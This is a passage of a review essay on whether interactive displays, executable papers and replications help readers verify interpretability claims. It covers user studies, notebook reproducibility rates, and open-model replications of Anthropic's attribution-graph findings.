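Two other studies are less encouraging. In *Communicating data*, Li, Brossard and colleagues showed 517 people graphs about the nuclear fuel cycle that varied in format, interactivity and named source. Viewers tended to judge the data by how much they already trusted such information and by cues like the source. A well-known laboratory's name at the top of a page could influence readers in the same way. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports large randomized experiments on three tasks in which people made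 decisions with an AI system's help. Interactive explanations made the help seem more useful, but they improved decisions only a little and may have reinforced people's existing biases.

### Whether pictures of a unit help people predict it

The first careful tests of interpretability displays on people used feature visualizations, the kind of synthetic image that much of the Circuits work in Distill relied on. To make one, a computer starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit in the network responds as strongly as possible. Many researchers believed that these images showed what causes the unit to respond. They thought photographs might mislead because dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always appear with the rest of the dog, which makes it hard to tell whether the unit responds to the eyes or the whole dog.

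Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this belief in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw a set of reference images for one unit, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Because they had to pick one, a greater readiness to say yes could not raise their scores, so the scores reflect discrimination. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit. These scores correspond to d′ values of about 1.3 and 2.0 (in a forced choice, d′ is √2 times the z of the share correct). Without the reference images, participants were close to guessing.

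The displays helped people, and the simple one helped more than the sophisticated one. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs, so confidence was a fair guide to accuracy here. In a second experiment, people with experience of such networks did no better than lay people. Participants did slightly but not significantly better on units hand-picked for being interpretable than on random ones, which is reassuring about the selection of displayed examples, at least for this network. But the two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, and the task was easy by design, because the researchers chose the new photographs from those with the highest and lowest activations.

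A year later, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reported a harder test. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the one that would activate the unit more strongly. This requires people to predict the effect of an intervention, so it comes closer to testing whether they understand what drives the unit. The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each of them one kind of reference image or none. People with no reference images were right about 60% of the time, and people with feature visualizations about 67%. Photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images all gave 66% or 67%. Two of the researchers also took the test as experts, and the reference images gave them a similar advantage.

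Across the two studies, people using feature visualizations could recognize other images that activate a unit quite well, but they were much less successful at working out which part of an image the unit was responding to. A reader browsing the top examples for "Texas" may likewise learn to predict which texts activate the feature without learning what in those texts activates it. Other researchers have kept using the second task, and *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) applied a version of it to newer visualizations with 191 people.

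### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly study sparse autoencoder features and written explanations, and many of their user studies don't measure discrimination. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students spent about two hours looking at displays and answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable. Their answers show how readily they accept a feature as meaningful, but not whether they would be right about its meaning. The annotators in the BERT study readily found patterns even for arbitrary directions. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool for explaining such analyses and acknowledges that its user study was limited to subjective ratings and short sessions.

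Other studies let people explore freely. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave each participant a two-hour session, including a tutorial and practice questions to make sure they could read the displays. This is a sensible way to learn how people use a tool, but it provides no true and false claims on which to score their judgement. *ConceptViz* (2025) tested an interactive feature explorer on 12 students. One user who was looking for superhero features tried a nearby feature on new inputs and found that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. The user could then reject a label that might have looked fine on a static page. This case shows that interactive displays can improve judgement, but not how often they do.

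A better design has people commit to an explanation and then make predictions from it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at five images that strongly activated a feature, wrote down what it seemed to respond to, and predicted how strongly it would respond to other images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. At that rate, a hundred features would take each person about 20 hours.

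Researchers often have language models do the judging and use a few people to check them, partly because of cost. For *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions, which matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. This agreement supports using the model to score explanations, but it doesn't show whether a polished display would mislead a human reader.

*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) compared static and interactive explanations of a bird identification model by showing mock-ups of both to 24 people. The interactive versions had a slider that hid less important parts, labels that appeared when the user pointed at the image, or menus for changing the bird, for example by turning a red wing blue, to see the effect on the model's answer. Participants liked the labels best, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ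 significantly between versions.

The menus let participants run small experiments. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one setting at a time and put it back before changing the next, as a scientist would. Six people used the menus to correct a misreading of a static explanation. But half of the participants found the menus overwhelming, since six menus with two options each allow 64 different birds. Participants found them harder to use than any other control, so a designer who went by user satisfaction might well remove them.

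In the clearest recent example, people's confidence rose much more than their accuracy after they saw written explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its own answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more right answers out of 700. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, and the study tested a model's description of itself, not a display of its internals. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites earlier experiments in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

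There is also evidence on the other side. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports interviews with people who were using a model that detects fake reviews. When the display only highlighted predictive words, people ignored them or made up reasons that were often wrong. When it also described the broader language patterns behind the words, they weighed the explanations and relied on the model more selectively. But they tended to accept explanations that matched their own rules of thumb, so being selective may not have made them more accurate.

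*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that results differ so much from task to task because an explanation can help only to the extent that it adds to what people can already work out. In a deception task where people did poorly on their own, all three kinds of explanation it analysed reliably improved their decisions. By this reasoning, displays of features should help a lot, because nobody can guess what a feature responds to without evidence. Borowski and colleagues' results fit this, since people who saw no images performed close to chance.

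### Understanding as a condition of criticism

Defenders of interactive formats can accept much of this evidence and still argue that readers must understand a claim before they can criticize it. The arrows in an attribution graph describe a corrected model on a single prompt. A reader who thinks they describe how Claude always answers such questions will object to the wrong things or to nothing. An interactive figure that clears up this misunderstanding has helped with verification even if the reader never finds a mistake. The six people who corrected their misreading of the bird explanations had to do so before they could say anything useful about the model.

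The reply is correct but incomplete, because understanding a claim is different from knowing what would count against it. A reader may follow every step from Dallas to Texas to Austin without knowing how many other groups of features could have supported an equally neat explanation. Michael and colleagues also raise the problem that material which is easy to take in tends to feel true. A clearer explanation may therefore make readers more able to criticize a claim but less inclined to. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the error. Clarity should help readers notice when a label doesn't fit the texts below it, but it can't help them notice prompts that the authors left out, and it may make the remaining account seem more complete than it is.

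### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experimenters would need claims whose truth they already know. They could take 40 claims about an open model, leave 20 well-tested ones as they are and plant an error in each of the others. Some errors should be visible to anyone who explores the figure, such as a "Texas" label on features that fire on place names across the South. Others should concern what the figure omits, such as calling a mechanism general when it is absent from most prompts. Participants would accept or reject each claim and say how confident they were.

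One group would read static papers and another the interactive articles. A third should get static papers with all the evidence from the interactive articles printed in an appendix, since readers of the interactive articles might otherwise do better only because they saw more evidence. A fourth could use the interactive articles after writing down one way the claim might be wrong, because *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that explanations don't limit trust unless something makes people question them. All four groups should also take a test of understanding, for the reason Dragicevic and Jansen give.

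*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) recommends recruiting people who know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to verify the answer without it. It also warns against testing people on an AI system that is nearly always right, because trusting every answer then works well and no kind of explanation looks harmful. Making half of the claims false avoids this. The experimenters should first run a pilot in which people see only the claims, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests, and replace any claims that people can judge without evidence.

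If the third premise is right, d′ should be higher for the interactive articles than for the papers with appendices, at least on errors that the figure exposes. Under the opposing thesis, d′ should be no higher, c should be lower, and confidence in wrong answers should be greater.

The experiment would have to be larger than most recent ones. Suppose readers vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 on both d′ and c, and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two versions. They would need roughly 60 readers per version to detect a difference of 0.3 in d′, about 800 to detect the small drop in the invented example, and only about 15 to detect the much larger shift in readiness in that example. Studies with one or two dozen participants can therefore easily find that a display makes people readier to accept claims, but would usually miss a moderate improvement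 in their ability to tell which claims are true.

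## Executable papers and how often their code still runs

An executable article is meant to let readers rerun the computation behind a claim when they can't tell from a figure whether the claim is true. This works only if the code runs and keeps running after publication, which is the fourth premise. Most of the evidence comes from biology, where several publishers have tried the format and researchers have rerun thousands of published notebooks.

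### What an executable article has to contain

According to *Ten Simple Rules for Reproducible Research in Jupyter Notebooks* (Rule, Birmingham et al., 2018), repeating an analysis requires, besides the code, the data, the software the code relies on (its dependencies), a description of the computer setup, and an explanation of how these fit together. Any of these can fail even when the others are fine.

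Code that worked for its author can fail for a reader. A notebook consists of cells, which the author can run in any order, and results stay in memory after the author edits or deletes the cell that produced them. Suppose an author loads 100 prompts in one cell, removes ten of them in another, and then deletes the second cell. The notebook's figure still shows the results for 90 prompts, but a reader who runs the notebook from top to bottom gets a figure for 100. Rule and colleagues therefore advise authors to restart their notebooks regularly and rerun every cell.

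Data are often missing. The code may point to a file on the author's own computer, or the article may link to a page that has moved. In *Toward a woven literature*, a review of executable publishing, Karakuzu (2025) reports that 20% of links to outside code and data go bad. Some datasets are also too large or too sensitive to share. In those cases, Rule and colleagues suggest releasing processed data so that readers can at least rerun the later stages of the analysis. For an attribution graph, this could mean publishing the full, unpruned graph, which readers could prune and group themselves without running the model.

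If the author lists a dependency without its version number, readers will usually get the latest version, where functions may have been renamed or default settings changed. The same can happen with the dependency's own dependencies. A container, most commonly a Docker image, avoids much of this problem by packaging the code with all the software it needs, in the versions the author used.

Someone still has to pay for the machine that runs a container. Samota (2022), in *Exploring how technical and social advances can overcome the hurdles of reproducibility*, describes trying to build interactive figures for the biology journal eLife, which helped fund the work. One candidate analysis used 15 tools and took ten days to run. A second involved too much data, and a third was so new that its researchers had not settled on a procedure. Samota chose a fourth, an existing viewer for gene activity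 in wheat, but it had bugs that its developer couldn't work on at the time. The simpler prototype that followed was a box plot.

This was one doctoral project, and a publisher's engineers might have got further. But few interpretability results would be easier to put inside an article, because tracing a circuit requires running a language model, and training a transcoder takes far longer than a reader will wait.

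### What happened when publishers tried it

In April 2017 the journal F1000Research added widgets from the start-up Code Ocean to five articles. Ingraham (2017) explains in *Reanalyse(a)s* that readers could press a "Run" button to repeat an analysis inside the article, and could also edit the code or upload their own data. The software came in Docker containers, so readers had nothing to install. Runs typically took between 20 seconds and a couple of minutes. Readers had to register, and a free account included one hour of computing a month.

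All five articles reanalyzed other researchers' data. One dealt with a surprising report that gene activity depends more on an animal's species than on the type of tissue. The critics attributed this to batch effects, which are differences caused by processing samples in separate groups. When they corrected for these, the samples grouped by tissue instead. A reader who doubts the correction can remove it from the code and see whether the original pattern returns. This is a good use of the format because the argument depends on a choice in the analysis that readers can test. The widget made the criticism easier to check, but the critics had found the problem without one, using data they could already obtain.

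eLife's experiment was more ambitious. The journal started work on reproducible papers in 2017, first with a company called Substance and later with another called Stencila. A working prototype appeared on 20 February 2019, according to NISO's *eLife's Computationally Reproducible Articles, Code Ocean, and the Future of the "Print" Journal* (2019). In August 2020 eLife launched Executable Research Articles, which let authors of published papers post a second version with the code built in. Readers could change the code and rerun it in the browser without affecting the published article, or download the whole package and substitute their own data. They could not comment on the code, as eLife's *Welcome to a new ERA of reproducible publishing* acknowledged. A reader who found a bug therefore had nowhere on the page to report it.

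By March 2021 there were six of these articles. infoDOCKET (2021) reported that GigaByte, a journal from another publisher, had also released its first. In the same month, Guizzardi, Bentley and Maciocci described some practical limits in *Announcing the next phase of Executable Research Articles*. Most of the articles relied on one large Docker image of popular packages, which started quickly, but authors who needed anything less common had to build their own. Some early users also had databases that they could not upload to the cloud.

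eLife interviewed six of the authors, and all of them were positive about the format. Simon Tragust, who already had a complete annotated script, expected the conversion to be a small step but found it "a bit trickier than expected" and depended on help from the journal's team. The team had to adapt its tools for Karl Huang's article, the first to use a Jupyter notebook. Matteo Mancini thought the extra work was almost nil for anyone who already kept their analysis in a notebook. Matt Nolan did not think the format had made the main message of the paper clearer, and valued it for transparency and reuse. These are the accounts of people who finished, published by the journal that was promoting the format, so they cannot tell us how many authors gave up or never started.

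Mancini had also put the article's figures online before publication, so reviewers could open them from a link in the caption. Most executable versions of eLife papers came after acceptance, too late to influence peer review.

The format did not grow much further. Guizzardi and colleagues had planned another 18 months of development, including a way to edit code in eLife's own manuscript editor. eLife then decided to invest only in technology for reviewing and publishing preprints, stopped running its innovation programme separately, and handed the manuscript editor to another organization. The announcement doesn't mention executable articles, so it is only a guess that this decision ended them. Samuel and Mietchen counted 12 executable articles in 2023, with none added for over a year, and Karakuzu describes the format as no longer actively maintained. In September 2025 a recorded demonstration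 of the format was still the latest post on eLife's technology blog. The Stencila site on eLife's domain still had a working front page in July 2026, but this doesn't show whether its articles run.

At Image Processing On Line, a journal of image algorithms, reviewers examine the source code along with the article, and each article comes with a demo in which readers can run the algorithm on their own images. Readers who suspect that a method for removing noise works only on the authors' photographs can upload a worse photograph and look at the result. This works well for image processing because many of the algorithms take only seconds per picture and people can often see whether they have worked. Readers can't judge an attribution graph from Neuronpedia by eye in this way.

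NeuroLibre, a Canadian platform for neuroscience, hosts 19 executable preprints. Before it publishes one, a person and an automated assistant rebuild the software environment and confirm that the code produces the expected output. Karakuzu notes that this screening involves no scientific evaluation. Keeping technical screening separate from scientific review seems sensible, since a person can spot a missing file without knowing anything about brain imaging.

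*Living Papers*, by Heer, Conlen and colleagues, describes a toolkit that reduces what authors have to maintain. An author writes one source file, and the software turns it into an interactive web page, a PDF and a package of reusable code. If the interactive page stops working, the PDF remains. The toolkit can also run Python in the reader's browser, so the author doesn't have to maintain a server, although the page takes a few seconds longer to load.

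One of their sample articles lets readers switch between statistical procedures and confidence levels to see whether a conclusion depends on them. This is a limited form of reanalysis, because readers can choose only from options whose images the author computed beforehand. The PDF version shows only the default choice. Heer and colleagues evaluated the toolkit by making examples with it, and did not test whether it helped readers check claims.

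### Rerunning notebooks by the thousand

Few papers are executable in this full sense, but many come with notebooks. To find out how many still work, Samuel and Mietchen searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, in March 2023 and found 27,271 notebooks linked to 3,467 papers. They then tried to run 15,817 of the Python notebooks automatically and compare the results with those saved in the original files.

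| Stage | Notebooks | Share that gave identical results |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 | 3% |
| Attempted | 15,817 | 6% |
| Dependencies installed | 10,388 | 8% |
| Ran without error | 1,203 | 73% |
| Gave identical results | 879 | |

The success rate could be 3%, 6%, 8% or 73%, depending on which notebooks are counted. The 3% counts over 11,000 notebooks as failures although nobody tried to run them. The 8% excludes 5,429 that failed because their dependencies would not install, which is an obstacle for readers too. The 6% is probably the most useful for someone about to download a notebook, since it covers every attempt. The 73% is encouraging about the results of notebooks that ran to the end, but it leaves out the far larger number that crashed.

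Missing software was the main problem. In 6,588 cases the notebook stopped because it couldn't find or load a package, and in 1,249 because it couldn't find or open a file. Samuel and Mietchen recorded only the first error in each notebook, so many that stopped at a missing package might have later failed on a missing file.

Over three-quarters of the notebooks came from repositories with ten or more notebooks, so a few large projects heavily influence the totals. The share of papers with working code could therefore be quite different from the share of notebooks that run.

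Notebooks from newer repositories did not generally do better than those from older ones, even though the software around older notebooks has had more time to change. The comparison is rough, because an old repository can contain new notebooks, but it suggests that many of these notebooks never worked on anyone's computer but the author's. If so, checking notebooks before publication would do more good than trying to preserve them afterwards.

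Listing dependencies seems to make a large difference to whether a notebook that runs gives the same results as before. At least 353 of the 879 notebooks that gave identical results came with a list of dependencies, compared with only one of the 324 that ran but gave different results. Authors who list dependencies may also be more careful in other ways. But Samuel and Mietchen doubt that other causes of different output, such as random numbers or cells run out of order, would correlate so closely with whether a notebook has a list.

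An earlier and much larger study by Pimentel and colleagues covered over 800,000 notebooks of all kinds from GitHub. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% of them ran to the end and 4% gave the same results. So about one in six of the notebooks that ran matched the original, compared with nearly three in four of the biomedical notebooks that ran. GitHub has many notebooks from coursework and abandoned experiments, which probably explains some of the difference. Neither study gives much support to the idea that readers can easily rerun a notebook's code.

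### What a patient person can fix

Automated studies understate how often a reader could get the code to run. Samuel and Mietchen's software made no repairs, did not use Docker images supplied by the authors, and made no allowance for code written for graphics processors. A person who sees that a package is missing can often install it within a minute.

Kashiwa and colleagues tested notebooks by hand. They started from all 1,239 papers that *Nature* published in 2024, collected the authors' code, and took one notebook from each of 19 randomly chosen repositories. They read the documentation, searched for missing data and, after setting up the software, spent up to an hour on any remaining errors.

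Only two of the 19 notebooks reproduced their results. One first needed a change to a file path, which its documentation explained, so an automated test would have counted it as a failure. Two more had no clear result when the hour ran out: one needed a file from an enormous dataset, and the other was still running. The remaining 15 failed, 11 because data files were neither in the repository nor linked from the paper's data statement, and four because of problems with packages.

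In an hour, a reader can repair a file path but can't recreate lost data. AI coding agents could probably now attempt such repairs on thousands of notebooks, but they couldn't recreate lost data either. The authors might send the missing file if asked, but one of the main advantages of an executable article is that readers don't need the authors' cooperation.

With only 19 notebooks, the true success rate could plausibly be between 1% and 33%. Samuel and Mietchen also cite a detailed study of 22 notebooks from five biomedical papers, in which researchers tried some manual fixes and reproduced three. Together the two studies give five successes in 41, or 12%, twice the automated rate of 6%. But the samples are too small and too different to show how much of the difference came from manual effort.

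The *Nature* papers were also recent, so their notebooks had little time to stop working. Kashiwa and colleagues left out code that needed specialized hardware, which would exclude much interpretability work.

Running the code also does little for readers who can't connect it to the paper. Kashiwa and colleagues found that 29% of the scientific notebooks in their collection had no explanatory text. In the 19 they read closely, fewer than one in ten passages of text interpreted a result. A reader might rerun such a notebook successfully and still not know which sentence of the paper it supports.

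### Whether the output has to be identical

Samuel and Mietchen counted a notebook as a full success only if its output was identical. This test is easy to automate but too strict for many purposes, because a program that uses random numbers may give slightly different results each time, and a different processor may round numbers differently. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (Hossain and Koop, 2025) gives an example where only the display changes. Notebooks shorten large tables by replacing the middle with dots, so the outputs no longer match if the reader's computer shows two columns at each edge instead of three.

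One proposed method scores each output from 0 to 1 by how similar it is to the original output. Decimal numbers count as the same if they differ by no more than a billionth. For lists, the score is the share of items that match. For text, it depends on how many characters match and whether they are in the same order. The method was tested on 15 notebooks.

This is more forgiving, but similar output can still lead to a different conclusion. For two words of equal length with no shared opening letters, and with their matching letters in the same order, their text score reduces to

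(2m/n + 1) / 3

where n is the length of each word and m is the number of matching letters. "Austin" and "Boston" have six letters each and share three in the same places, so they score 0.67. If a rerun of the Dallas experiment produced "Boston", the claim would be in serious trouble, whatever the score. If the probability of "Austin" changed from 0.412 to 0.409, on the other hand, nobody should care, although the two numbers are far more than a billionth apart.

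A better test would start from the claim. Before publication, authors could state what result the claim requires and how much it may vary, for example that suppressing the "Texas" features must at least halve the probability of "Austin". This would also make them specify what would count against the claim. A short script could then check the result after every run, so readers would know at once whether a difference from the published result mattered.

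An exact rerun repeats any mistakes in the original analysis, though it may help readers find them. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper whose notebook let others repeat the analysis, which ultimately led to the paper's retraction. For a sceptic, working code is mainly useful as a starting point, because it shows exactly what the authors did and can be changed one step at a time.

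### Distill's notebooks and OpenAI's Microscope

Much of the Distill research on image networks used Lucid, an ageing software library for making feature visualizations. Its GitHub page lists notebooks for four Distill articles, including *Feature Visualization* and *Activation Atlas*. Readers could open them in Colab, a free service that runs notebooks on Google's computers, and generate the images without installing anything. At the time, few if any interpretability papers had come closer to being executable.

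Lucid runs on version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. After Colab moved to version 2, users could still switch a notebook to version 1 with a single line of code, until Colab dropped this option in August 2022. Nobody has updated Lucid since February 2023, and its repository is now archived (closed to further changes), according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

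In notebook.community's copy of the tutorial notebook, *Lucid*, the first cell installs version 0.2.3 of the library and then requests TensorFlow 1 from Colab. Colab now returns an error for such requests, as Reza_shafiloo reported in a forum post, *Tensorflow 1 is unsupported in Colab*, after trying to run a different notebook. Another user suggested installing the old version by hand, which worked for some people but not others. Unless the reader finds a workaround, the Lucid tutorial will probably stop before it produces any images.

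Lucid's developers had recorded which version of the library to use and which version of TensorFlow it needed, as Rule and colleagues recommend. The notebook broke when the free service it relied on stopped supplying the old software. Karakuzu warns about Colab because Google can change the underlying software at any time. A Docker image would have kept a copy of the old software.

Running the notebooks elsewhere isn't always easy either. One user reported on GitHub that they couldn't get an *Activation Atlas* notebook to work on their own machine, even with a late release of TensorFlow 1, and wondered whether anyone had tested it outside Colab. A volunteer has since adapted a copy of Lucid, also on GitHub, to TensorFlow 2 because Colab had dropped TensorFlow 1. This makes the methods usable again, but a reader who gets a different image from the adapted copy can't easily tell whether the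 original result was fragile or the adaptation changed something.

Nobody seems to have tested all of the Distill notebooks systematically, so the share that still works is unknown. The published articles store their feature visualizations as images, so readers don't need Lucid to see them. Readers can therefore still inspect the results even where the notebook code no longer runs, because displaying a stored image requires much less than generating it.

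OpenAI's Microscope, launched in 2020, was a larger website of stored images. It showed visualizations for every neuron in eight well-known vision networks, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI Microscope tool visualizes neural network neurons to boost interpretability*. Each neuron had its own web address, so researchers could link to it in a paper or a message. Readers could then look at neighbouring neurons as well as the author's example, which helped them check whether the author had chosen selectively.

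It is unclear how much of Microscope still works. Because the images already exist, the site needs no machine learning software and should be cheap to keep online. But its value for verification depends on one company's willingness to host it. If its addresses stopped working, links in other people's papers would break, including links to neurons that those papers don't display.

### Archiving as a remedy

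Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine offer some protection. They use a program that visits a page and saves the files it loads. When someone later opens the archived page, their browser rebuilds it from those files. This can preserve an interactive figure very well, because the figure runs in the browser without the original server.

The archiving program's main weakness is that it saves only what it loads, and many interactive pages fetch extra files when the reader clicks on something. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes, for example, might load a feature's example texts only when the reader opens that feature. If the program opens no nodes, the archived graph will look complete, but clicking on the "Texas" node will bring up an empty panel, and most of the evidence for the graph will be missing.

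Archivists can work around this by recording a browsing session in which a person or a script opens every node. A simpler solution is for authors to provide all the files behind the figure as a single download and put a copy in a long-term repository. Kashiwa and colleagues preferred copies on Zenodo, one such repository, to those on GitHub, because a Zenodo copy is fixed in time and has a permanent identifier. The owner of a GitHub repository can change or delete its contents at any time. Samuel and Mietchen found that 122 of the repositories named in the papers they studied were no longer available.

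Live demos are much harder to save. When a reader types a prompt, the model runs on a server that the archive can't copy, so the text box on the archived page wouldn't work. To preserve the demo, someone would have to keep the model's weights, the transcoder, the code and a container, and later users would need a machine that can run them. Publishers of executable articles face a similar problem. In 2021, eLife and Stencila identified a need to archive a complete executable copy of each article and let readers download it. Running code in the browser, as Living Papers can, avoids the server, but Karakuzu still considers the long-term preservation of such articles an open problem.

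As a simple precaution, Rule and colleagues recommend storing a static copy of every notebook, with its results, as a web page or PDF, because in 20 years it may be the only version anyone can open. Readers can't rerun a static copy, but they can still read the code and see the original output. If they also had the full list of dependencies, later researchers would have a reasonable chance of rebuilding the experiment and could compare their results with the original ones.

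## What repeating interpretability work has found

Anthropic's March 2025 articles on attribution graphs let readers click through the features behind each diagram. But the articles describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights only Anthropic has. To repeat the work, outside researchers needed another model, transcoders for it, and software to compute the graphs. Several groups had all three within five months, and their experience shows which published materials replicators rely on.

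### Rebuilding the method

The articles explained how to compute an attribution graph, but at first no public software could do it. On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open library written by two participants in its fellowship programme, mentored by two of the original researchers. It came with examples on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and Neuronpedia offered a version that required no programming. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope project. Hanna and colleagues report that the library now handles models with up to 14 billion parameters.

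EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library, and the interpretability company Goodfire wrote its own version for internal use. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, published a joint report on their findings.

The separate implementations are better evidence for the method than circuit-tracer is, because they would not inherit a bug in Anthropic's code. But they are not fully independent. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, credits Anthropic with spending "significant time" helping other organizations understand the work and implement it properly. This makes it hard to know whether they could have implemented the method from the published description alone.

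The collaboration also tested the method's components, with four teams splitting the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues write in the joint report that cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic had used, generally did better than the simpler kind that imitates one layer at a time. Anthropic had found the same in its own models.

*CLT-Forge* (2026) introduced an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, which had been one of the harder parts to repeat. On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, its transcoders scored about as well as those from closed implementations. Training one for the Llama model took 17 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, which a university laboratory could probably afford but a curious reader could not.

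By August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, but that count doesn't show how many tested a published claim. Neuronpedia makes such tests easier to share. A graph's URL records which nodes the user selected and how they grouped them, so another person can open the same circuit, and software can read the features from the URL and intervene on them.

At first, Neuronpedia users could make, annotate and share graphs, but could not test them there by intervening on the model. In August 2025 the site added interventions, which Lin demonstrated on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the features for "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing those for "Texas" made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit, though not proof. When Lin added a California feature from outside the graph, the model answered "Sacramento",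 as Haiku had after a similar swap.

Adding interventions probably helped verification more than any improvement to the diagram could have. It let readers try to break a circuit without writing code, although only on supported models and with prompts of up to 64 tokens.

### What the small models reproduced

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. They traced one graph for Dallas and another for Oakland, and found groups of features for Texas and California. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303.

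They also repeated a finding about languages. Given a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, Gemma had separate features for basketball and for Spanish, as Anthropic had reported for its own model. When they reversed the Spanish features at twice their normal strength, Gemma continued the sentence in English and still wrote about basketball. The paper shows only one continuation with the intervention and one without, so it doesn't establish how often the intervention works.

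Lindsey and colleagues report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings and generally gave sensible graphs, though some pieces were missing and some features could not be interpreted. They also found the behaviours and mechanisms in the small models often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Replicators could therefore check the method and several kinds of finding, but the more surprising claims may depend on abilities that small models lack.

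### Comparing the graphs with a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a more demanding test, on a task that other researchers had already explained. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, researchers found neurons that lower the probability of years before the starting year and raise the probability of later ones. If attribution graphs work, they should lead to a similar mechanism.

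The earlier findings partly held up when Goodfire repeated the work. Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features, computed a graph for a sentence with the starting year 1711, and found influential features that favoured later years. It then ran the sentence with about 100 starting years and drew a grid for each feature, showing which ending years the feature promoted for each starting year.

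For some features, the grid contradicted the example texts. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" fired just before the larger years in lists of dates, so anyone browsing its examples would have labelled it "greater than". But its grid showed that it promoted years above 60 for nearly every starting year, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the output only when the war began in 1711, though its example texts contained many other numbers. A third, 14th in influence out of 137, promoted smaller years, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

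Goodfire isn't sure why the examples and grids disagree. The grids measure each feature on its own, but features may work differently in combination. The technique for drawing the grids also came from work on ordinary neurons. In addition, the team chose the features using a single prompt and picked by hand which ones to show. Selecting across many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit. Readers could not have discovered the disagreement by clicking through the interactive graph, because it covered only one starting year.

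The joint report raises a similar problem with addition. Other researchers have presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task look more like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders "shatter" the helix. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information while using few features at a time, but not for preserving the shape in which the model stores that information.

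If they are right, new implementations will keep finding the lookup table because all of them train transcoders towards roughly the same goal. Agreement between Anthropic, EleutherAI and Goodfire is then good evidence that they implemented the method correctly, but weak evidence that the model adds using a lookup table. To test whether it does, researchers need a method that doesn't use transcoders, such as the one used to find the helix.

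### What open models can't settle about Claude

Replicators could not test the original articles' claims about Haiku and could only look for the same mechanism in other models, with mixed results. The table also includes two findings from Anthropic's later experiments on introspection, which raised the same difficulty.

| Finding in a Claude model | Open model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the state before its capital | Gemma 2 2B | Reproduced |
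| Separate features for language and meaning | Gemma 2 2B | Reproduced |
| Plans a rhyme at the end of the previous line | Gemma 2 9B | Supporting evidence |
| Plans a rhyme at the end of the previous line | Llama 3.1 8B | Not found |
| Notices a concept added to its activity | Llama 3.1 405B | Not found |
| Represents a concept more strongly when told to think about it | Gemma 3 27B | Reproduced, but weaker |

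The rhyming claim has received the most attention. In Haiku, features for a planned rhyme such as "rabbit" were active at the preceding line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) found something similar in Gemma 2 9B. A feature for words that rhyme with "night" fired at the break before the second line, where planning would be useful, but not at the break after it. Intervening at the earlier break changed the rhyme. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding feature did not respond to the line break in this way, and intervening there did not change the rhyme.

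*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for a plan for the rhyme at the line break, where it was originally claimed to be, and found none in seven experimental settings with 444 test pairs and 8,640 generated lines. Interventions at the line break had no effect on the rhyme, but the same interventions changed it when the model was about to write the rhyming word, so the interventions themselves could work. A test without a transcoder also found nothing at the line break, which makes it less likely that the transcoders had missed the plan. The simplest reading is that these models choose the rhyme when they are about to write it.

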